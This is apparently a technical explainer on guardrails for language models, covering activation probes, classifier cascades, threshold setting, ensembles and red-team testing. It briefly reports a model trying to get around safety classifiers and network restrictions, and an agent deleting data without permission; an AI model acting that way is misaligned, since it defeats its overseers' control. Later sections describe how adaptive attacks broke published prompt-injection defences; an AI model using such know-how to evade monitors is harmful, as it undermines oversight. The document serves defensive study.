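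The same examples can train an activation probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained one on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. Let $\psi_t$ be the activations from all the model's layers at token $t$, joined into one long list. The probe applies the same logistic formula as a small text classifier to get a score $z_t$ and a probability $p_t$ that the exchange is harmful:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

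A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 4 means about 98%, and a score of −4 means about 2%.

The average over the last 16 tokens is

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose the name of a poison scores 20 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. The name's score alone would give a probability of harm close to 100%, but the average over all 16 tokens is −2.5, which gives about 8%. A passage in which all 16 tokens score 4 averages 4 and sets off an alarm. In live use, the probe replaces this window with a running average that gives older scores less and less weight, so the system has to store only one number.

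Averaging doesn't solve the problem, described earlier, of a harmful and a harmless exchange that share a harmless opening. The model's activations are identical throughout the opening, so the probe has to give both openings the same probability $p$. The usual training error is $-\ln p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. For the two openings together, it is

$$-\ln p - \ln(1-p),$$

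which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. This is why ordinary training gives the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this with their softmax weights $w_t$, which concentrate training on the highest scores. The complete error for an exchange with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual error and the constant $\tau$ in the weights has the value 1, as in their experiments. The table shows the effect on exchanges with 200 scored positions, where the opening takes up the first half.

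| Exchange and the probe's scores | Ordinary average error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: −4 in the opening, 4 afterwards | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful: −4 throughout | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless: −4 throughout | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless: −4, except for 4 at five positions | 0.12 | 3.97 |

The first row is the behaviour an operator wants, and only ordinary training penalises it. The second row shows that the probe can't avoid errors by calling everything harmless, because its score must still rise somewhere in a harmful exchange. In the last row, a brief false alarm leads to a large penalty.

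### Which parts of the design matter

Cunningham and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the design at a time, and tested the resulting detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, while shorter and much longer windows did worse. A probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. The weighted error also worked better than the 2025 method of using the highest score so far. Training on more than a quarter of the data did not improve the probe.

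The best probe nearly matched a separate detector fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, with almost no extra computation. For example, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests that it relied partly on the subject.

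He and colleagues attribute some of these false alarms to the softmax weights, which concentrate training on a few high-scoring passages. Their alternative trains on the average of the eight highest window scores, so a brief spike should count for less. For harmless examples, it also penalises suspicious scores that vary widely. At a 1% false positive rate, this method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming probes.

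The improvement was less clear in chemistry. The new method raised a Llama 3.1 model's score from 78.9% to 81.7% on a summary measure that emphasises low false positive rates, but results varied by 2 or 3 points between training runs. The method also doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from separate passages, because the eight windows can overlap almost entirely and one extreme token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it.

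The choice of activations made a bigger difference in chemistry. Most earlier probes read the residual stream, a running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. He and colleagues got better results by reading the outputs of a layer's components before they are added to the total. In chemistry, this improved the same summary score by 7 to 12 points on three models.

They also tested the probe on text written in ciphers, measuring AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 50%). The probe scored around 60% when the model couldn't decode the cipher. After they fine-tuned the model to decode it, the same probe scored up to 98.85% without retraining. This makes sense because a probe can only detect content that the model has decoded. The result is encouraging for companies that let customers fine-tune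 their models, although nobody in this test tried to fine-tune a model to evade the probe.

### How probes improve with scale

Each new model needs a new probe, and until recently a developer had to train the probe to find out how well it would work. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) shows that developers can often predict how well a probe will work from the size of the model and the number of labelled examples.

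They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels each. Their six datasets cover tasks such as recognising false statements, policy violations and harmful requests inside jailbreaks. They measured the error $E$ as 1 minus the AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

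$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}.$$

For a streaming probe that judged true and false statements on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, $A$ was 0.15 and $\alpha$ was 0.22. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cut the floor by about 14%. In other families, a doubling cut it by between 7% and 24%. With only $D$ labels, the error is

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}},$$

where $B$ was 3,400 for the same probe. The last fraction is the part of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe still has to cover. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. The floor is also about 0.10, so further labels would be almost useless. Cunningham and colleagues may have reached such a floor when three quarters of their data made no difference.

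Larger models also need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 to get halfway to its floor, and the largest needed 240.

Wu and Wei fitted these formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next size up. The predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This is useful for planning, but 0.02 is a large margin when the error is only about 0.06.

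The formulas can also help a developer choose between kinds of probe. Wu and Wei compared the streaming probe with a simpler one that reads only the last token at a single layer. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, they predicted that the simpler probe would be better with fewer than 9,300 labels, and the measured threshold was 9,100. Over many such choices, choosing by the formulas gave the better probe, or one almost as good, 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always choosing the streaming probe. The simpler probe gives only one result, at the end, so it can't replace a streaming probe where the operator wants to stop an answer partway.

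A low error doesn't guarantee a good guardrail. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while an operator might use only thresholds that flag fewer than one harmless exchange in a thousand. Two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at those thresholds. Wu and Wei also used fixed datasets, so their formulas don't predict how well a probe will work against attackers who adapt to it.

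### How training goes wrong

Synthetic examples may look very different from real traffic. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that the average input was more than 19,000 tokens long, probably because people paste in documents and continue old conversations. A detector trained on short, tidy questions has learned little about such inputs. An operator can recognize this problem when the false positive rate is much higher on real conversations than on synthetic examples. The detector may also miss real attacks that don't resemble the synthetic ones. This is harder to notice because successful attackers don't report it, but an operator can check for it by comparing detection rates on synthetic attacks and attacks written by people.

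A detector can also learn to flag the topic instead of the harm, so that its false alarms are concentrated in expert discussions of that topic. The improved 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small detectors are too limited to interpret advanced chemistry. He et al. report that their probe still has difficulty with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

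A direct way to test whether a detector recognises harm or only the topic is to change the harm while keeping most of the words. Wu and Wei built their datasets from such pairs. In one pair, the harmful request is for a home printer that makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is for a printer that makes stage money. A detector that has learned only the topic will give both requests similar scores. On several public datasets, probes came close to a perfect score with only 32 labelled examples, often because the words alone were enough to predict the label. A high score on one of these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises harm.

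Finally, a detector may memorise the attacks in its training data and then do worse on new kinds of disguise than on familiar ones. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods absent from the training variations. Larger input filters had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

Output filters did better on the unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these disguises damaged the model's answers and made them look more suspicious. Only the prompts used unfamiliar methods, so the answers may not have been new to the filter. A small gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks can therefore be falsely reassuring, and operators should check that the unfamiliar attacks still produce useful answers from an unguarded model.

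Developers should also set aside whole families of attack for testing, rather than a random selection of examples. A random selection would put close copies of the same jailbreak in both the training data and the test set, and a detector that had memorised it would appear to generalise.

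## Setting thresholds and combining detectors

A trained detector gives each exchange a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but stops more honest users. The right choice depends heavily on how rare attacks are, which is easy to overlook because test sets contain so many attacks.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

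In general, let $\pi$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right, the precision, is then

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Here $\pi$ is 0.00001. On a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99.95%. Its false positive rate would have to be about fifty times lower for half of its flags on live traffic to be correct.

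Whether 2% precision is good enough depends on what the system does with a flagged exchange. If it only blocks the exchange, it refuses one harmless exchange in 2,000 and wrongly refuses about 53 for every attack it stops. This is worthwhile if letting a harmful exchange through is more than 53 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is probably true of instructions for a nerve agent but not of a rude joke.

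Human review is harder to justify. At three minutes per flag, the day's flags would take about 255 hours to review, a full working day for 32 people. Reviewers would see some 50 false alarms for each real attack and might well start to dismiss the real ones too. The operator could have another model check the flags first. If that model passed on 95% of the real attacks and filtered out 99% of the false alarms, reviewers would get about 140 cases a day, of which about 90 would be real.

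Banning users after a single flag would be much worse, since nearly all banned users would be honest. Waiting for several flags would help if false alarms were random, because an honest user with 600 exchanges a month would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm but only a 0.4% chance of three or more. But false alarms are more likely for some honest users than for others. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may collect flags as quickly as an attacker, so an operator needs other evidence before a ban.

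OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a graduated response of this kind. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

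Harmful content is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy, and about 70 would break its policy on sexual content. To get these figures before release, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last answer in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and labelled the results automatically. The answers were unfiltered and mostly went to people who weren't attacking the model, so the figures don't measure how common attacks are. Requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer than these violations.

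OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and the formula shows why. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 51 in 100,000. Misbehaviour by the model itself can also be rare. Anthropic monitored internal completions from Claude Opus 5 and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of them.

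### Choosing a threshold

Because attacks are rare, an operator can treat ordinary traffic as harmless when choosing a threshold. The operator runs the detector on a sample, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that the desired share of scores lies above it. For a refusal rate of 0.05% and a sample of 100,000 exchanges, this is around the 50th highest score. Someone should still read the highest-scoring exchanges, in case a few are real attacks.

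The sample has to be large. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50 flags, but the number could easily be 14 higher or lower by chance. A sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three, too few to distinguish a good threshold from one that refuses twice as many people.

The data used to set a threshold also has to resemble the traffic that the detector will handle. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so two systems that were equally strict on WildChat differed almost twofold in use.

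An operator can set different thresholds for different accounts. On accounts where 1 exchange in 100 is harmful, about 95% of the flags from the detector in the illustration would be correct, which is a good argument for treating suspicious accounts more strictly. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, which refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

A milder response to a flag also makes a lower threshold easier to justify. OpenAI estimates that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those for earlier models. This creates friction for honest users, so ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex let them retry a prompt on a less capable model. Claude Fable 5 similarly falls back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 when Anthropic's classifiers detect cybersecurity use. An honest user then gets a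 weaker answer instead of none. An attacker gets the weaker model's answer too, so this works only if that model can't do much harm.

### Cascades

A cascade lets an operator use a compute-intensive detector without running it on everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, in which a check that took little compute rejected the vast majority of negative examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first work to combine activation probes with language-model monitors in a cascade.

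If the cheap detector costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one escalates a share $p$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring for AI agents that go beyond their instructions, uses this formula for a cascade of pattern rules and an LLM judge. It treats the rules as free and prices the judge at $0.0003 per step. The rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps, so the cascade cost about $77 per million steps, compared with $300 for running the judge on every step.

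Increasing the share of rogue behaviour from 1% to 20% raised the escalation rate only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The amount of computation a cascade needs therefore seems to depend mostly on how much harmless traffic looks suspicious. The rules in *StepShield* can also classify behaviour as rogue without escalating it when their confidence is high enough. This saves computation but lets the weaker detector block honest users, which is riskier than using it only to decide what to escalate.

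Anthropic's figures from 2026 show how the cheap detector can end up dominating the bill. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, both detectors were text classifiers. The cheap one cost about a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the total is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of it. Making the expensive classifier free would have saved less than a quarter. The better option was to replace the cheap classifier with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing and escalated about 5.5% of traffic in the final system. The total is then about 0.055, a reduction of roughly eight times. Both results match the figures that Cunningham and colleagues report.

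The cascade of two text classifiers used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier before it, but updating the more compute-intensive classifier had by itself already cut computation by a factor of three. Newer models and better engineering therefore mattered at least as much as the cascade at that stage.

The formula also hides a complication, because $c_2$ depends on how the operator runs the expensive detector. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) works out the cost of a language-model monitor from the text it reads and writes. In simplified form,

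$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} T_{\text{in}} + \kappa_{\text{out}} N_s T_{\text{out}},$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, the two $\kappa$ are prices per token, and $N_s$ is the number of verdicts that the operator averages for each score. Several monitors in the paper average five verdicts. Prices per token differ by roughly a factor of ten between tiers of models.

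How often the monitor runs can matter even more. In a conversation of 40 messages with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens, while a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message reads 410,000 tokens. Storing earlier calculations avoids much of this work, but an operator who estimates costs from short conversations may still underestimate them.

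### What the cheap detector lets through

When a cascade blocks only what the expensive detector confirms, the error rates multiply. Let $R_1$ and $F_1$ be the recall and false positive rate of the cheap detector, and $R_2$ and $F_2$ the rates of the expensive one on the exchanges it receives. For the whole cascade,

$$R = R_1 R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = F_1 F_2.$$

Anthropic's final system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges went through. A probe that flags one exchange in 18 would be useless for blocking, but it can still work well as the first stage of a cascade.

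The equation for $R$ also shows the main weakness of the design. An attack that the first-stage detector misses never reaches the second-stage detector, however good the second one is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first-stage classifier in their initial cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

Sending a random sample of cleared traffic to the expensive detector would find very few such misses, because they are so rare. If the cheap detector missed 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges in the illustration each day, a random check of 0.1% of cleared traffic would include one of them about every 200 days. Checking exchanges just below the threshold would probably find more, but not the attacks that the cheap detector rates as completely harmless. Red-teamers are more likely to find those.

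### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several detectors on the same exchange to make fewer errors. The simplest version blocks an exchange if either of two filters flags it. If each filter misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss only

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%.$$

If one filter misses half of the attacks that get past the other, they jointly miss 2.5%, ten times as many.

The calculation leaves out the additional harmless exchanges that this rule can flag. Two filters that each wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges may together flag almost 0.1%. To get back to 0.05%, the operator has to raise both thresholds, and each filter then misses more attacks.

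Averaging the two scores often works better. A harmless exchange gets a high average only if both detectors rate it fairly high or one rates it very high. When the detectors make different mistakes, fewer harmless exchanges get a high average, so the operator can lower the threshold. The next table shows the effect in a simple model, where scores follow bell curves with the same spread for harmful and harmless exchanges. Each detector alone misses 5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.05%, and the threshold for the average is set to give the same false positive rate.

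| Correlation between the detectors' errors | Attacks missed by the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% |

Blocking when either of two independent detectors flags the text would miss about 0.5% of attacks at this false positive rate. Real results will be worse than those in the table, especially in the top row, because attackers search for text that both detectors score low.

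To see how independent real detectors are, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks in their red-teaming data by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from their probe and a text classifier agreed less than those from two text classifiers, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because the probe examines different evidence.

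Low agreement between detectors is weak evidence that combining them helps, since a detector that gave random scores would also disagree with the others. More convincingly, averaging the probe's scores with the larger text classifier's let through substantially fewer attacks than using either alone. This combination also did better than averaging the two text classifiers, which took more computation and improved only modestly on the larger one alone.

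The benefit may well be smaller in practice. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which slightly favours the ensembles. This probably matters less for the probe and text classifier, where equal weights did almost as well. A bigger concern is that earlier red-teaming had targeted systems built from text classifiers. If the test attacks came from that work, the attackers had practised against one detector in the ensemble but not the other. Someone who attacked both might find shared weaknesses.

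OpenAI also tries to keep its protections from failing together. For biological risks, it trains the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but the model and the classifiers could still make the same errors.

### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues' final system combines a cascade and an ensemble. A probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

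$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives a score of 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives −5 instead, the final score is −0.6 and the exchange continues. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only if its score is negative enough. Exchanges below the escalation threshold depend on the probe alone, so they don't benefit from the ensemble.

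In a fixed test, a combination like this stopped more attacks than the text classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computation. The reduction in computation was smaller in production, where the classifier had to process 5.5% of exchanges. This may be because real traffic contains more borderline material or because Anthropic chose a more cautious threshold.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate with a shadow deployment, in which the system scored live traffic but didn't block anything. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries. A shadow deployment lets developers count refusals before users experience them, but it doesn't test the system against adaptive attackers, since they get no refusals to learn from.

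The paper compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by 87%, but its own comparison of four systems suggests otherwise.

| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
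| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The separate classifiers in the first row are Anthropic's newer implementation of the 2025 design. The final system refuses about 32% fewer exchanges than they do, but more than either design in between. Out of 10 million exchanges a day, the final system would refuse about 5,000, while the cascade of two text classifiers would refuse about 3,600.

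The 0.38% increase is also a weak baseline, because it was not statistically significant and the detectors covered only chemical weapons. The newer detectors also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Even the rates in the table aren't perfectly comparable. The paper's appendix says they come from the first week after each system's deployment, while the main text says the final system's 0.05% comes from the month of shadow traffic. The systems also guarded different models at different times, so the gap of 0.014 percentage points between the last two rows could partly reflect a change in what people asked about.

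The large reduction in computation is much harder to dismiss. If the separate classifiers in the table increased the computation needed to run the model by about as much as the 2025 originals did (23.7%), the final system increases it by less than 1%. Red-teamers also found serious vulnerabilities in it at a lower rate than in any of the others. Anthropic therefore seems to have built a system that needs much less computation, is probably stronger, and has a refusal rate similar to those of its recent predecessors.

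### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but according to the company, the first tier for GPT-6 Astra is a set of fast classifiers that detect whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some read the model's activations, and others are updated versions of the topical classifiers from earlier releases. If any of them flags the conversation, it goes to the second tier, a language model trained to reason about safety. That model decides which category in OpenAI's list of threats the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk answers.

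A detector that recognises only the subject would be a poor basis for blocking, since it would also block biologists' legitimate requests. In the first tier, however, a false alarm only uses extra computation, so OpenAI can escalate whenever any one detector raises a flag. Recognising biology is also easier than recognising harm, so the lightweight first-tier detectors are less likely to miss an undisguised request.

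The design is more expensive to run in services where the subject is common. A biology company's chatbot would send nearly everything to the second tier, whereas Anthropic's probe would try to separate harmful biology from the rest. The design also gives attackers a reason to hide the subject, for instance by using innocent names for chemicals. Classifiers that read activations may help, since He and colleagues found that a probe could detect text in a cipher once the model could decode it.

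The second tier resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, the open model that reads an operator's written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that such a model is a bad choice for checking everything because it can take a lot of time and computation. The report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. On two public test sets, the 20-billion-parameter version did as well as the 120-billion-parameter one, so an operator building a similar cascade could reasonably start with the smaller model.

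OpenAI runs another cascade while its most capable models are writing. It introduced this cascade with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and uses it for higher-risk cases. When the model's activations suggest that it may be about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check. If the check confirms the danger, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the answer resumes, so a false alarm usually only delays an honest user's answer.

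GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions while the model works, and can pause or end a conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume, which again makes a false alarm less disruptive. Running the monitor in parallel avoids delays, but OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also says the monitor uses a significant amount of computing power.

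### Judging new figures from the laboratories

OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline conversations from real traffic, cases its investigators want the system to catch, and synthetic conversations. Such a set helps compare versions of a detector, but it can't show what share of flags would be right on live traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

In a test by the nonprofit SecureBio, which OpenAI also reports, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI had changed both the model's training and its classifiers, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from stricter thresholds.

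The security vendor NeuralTrust describes a cascade for Claude Opus 5 that resembles the one Cunningham and colleagues built but targets hacking. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language-model classifier. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the new classifiers will trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the share of cases that triggered them fell from 42% to 5%.

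These figures don't necessarily mean that the detectors became more accurate, because Anthropic also changed the policy. Everyone may now use Opus 5 to look for security flaws in source code, but the system still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want. A detector with a shorter list of forbidden requests will raise fewer flags even if its accuracy stays the same. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and count how often each flags requests that both policies permit.

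## Testing against attackers who adapt

A test on a fixed set of attacks measures how well a guardrail stops those attacks, but operators usually want to know how hard it is to find an attack that works. To find out, testers have to attack the guardrail, see what it blocks, and change their attacks accordingly. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that detectors of adversarial images can do well on fixed attacks and still fail against adapted ones. Many developers of defences for language models still used fixed sets, or ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

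### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. The developers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences fall into four families:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions in it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text, and RPO adds protective wording found by an optimisation program.
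- Three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Four are filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small text classifiers of the BERT type, and Google has not published the design of the fourth.
- Two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different, harmless request. If the agent takes the same action again, the action probably came from an injected instruction and not from the user.

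All the attacks use the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each works, keeps the best, and uses them to propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. A gradient method uses the model's weights to calculate which words to change. In reinforcement learning, an attacker model gets five tries at a time, and training makes it more likely to write whatever scored well. In the search method, one language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and another marks the results from 1 to 10. The fourth method was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the methods that seemed most likely to work.

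The attackers had generous access. The gradient method needs a copy of the model. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacker model received the methods section of the paper that described the defence. When the search program attacked filters, it received each filter's verdict and its confidence score, which outsiders normally can't see. The human competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that a defence might be running.

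The table shows results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rates are shares of attack goals, and the search could use up to 800 queries per goal. The median leaves out goals the search never reached.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
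| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Three of the four filters failed in at least 90% of cases, and PIGuard failed in 71%. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. But the search usually took only a few dozen queries.

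Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes. PIGuard and Protect AI already cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by almost half, yet Protect AI stopped only a tenth of the attacks. PIGuard stopped more, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage at a threshold honest users could tolerate.

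The other defences did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, on all of them against Circuit Breakers, and in every case against StruQ. The search succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported 2%. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little. In tests on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attackers didn't know the design and in 95% when they knew it fully.

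The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, even without a defence, so any defence tested with it would have seemed perfect. The adaptive search achieved 75% of the attack goals whether or not Prompt Guard was running.

### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

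People's advantage over the program seems to have come mostly from having many people with different ideas. Up to 500 people worked on each scenario, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the other two did worse than the program, so the result doesn't mean that a typical person was better than the program. A program might gain something similar from many independent runs.

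The competition also shows why it matters what a success rate measures. In one challenge, 23.8% of submissions against an agent succeeded with Prompt Guard running, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. A more likely explanation is that the prizes rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept resubmitting shorter versions.

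Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each developer's own test where they could. The table's row for Protect AI also leaves out some goals that its filter made impossible for technical reasons. The figures are good evidence that fixed tests had been misleading, but they are not a reliable ranking of the defences.

The team also left out agents that fix their whole plan before reading any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most scenarios. These agents can do fewer kinds of task. Because the study didn't test them, it is not evidence against permissions and other restrictions enforced outside the model.

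### Anthropic's four designs

The best evidence for guardrails comes from a different kind of test, in which Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks in four successive classifier systems. The test used eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

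| Design | Guarded model | Queries | Serious weaknesses | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

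The paper gives the counts and rates, and the intervals follow from a standard calculation. If weaknesses turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. When testers have found $k$ weaknesses, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from $\lambda_L$ to $\lambda_U$, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid \lambda_L) = 0.025 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \le k \mid \lambda_U) = 0.025.$$

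For the final system, $k = 1$, so the second equation becomes

$$e^{-\lambda_U}(1+\lambda_U) = 0.025,$$

which gives $\lambda_U \approx 5.57$. Dividing by 0.198 million queries gives the upper limit of 28.1 per million.

The intervals for the first and last designs overlap for most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates could be equal, but a direct comparison also leaves that possibility open. If both designs had the same true rate and the testers found 14 weaknesses in total, the chance that no more than one would be in the final system is about 15%. Even finding no weaknesses in the final system would have proved little, because zero in 198,000 queries has an upper limit of 18.6 per million, almost exactly the rate observed for the first design.

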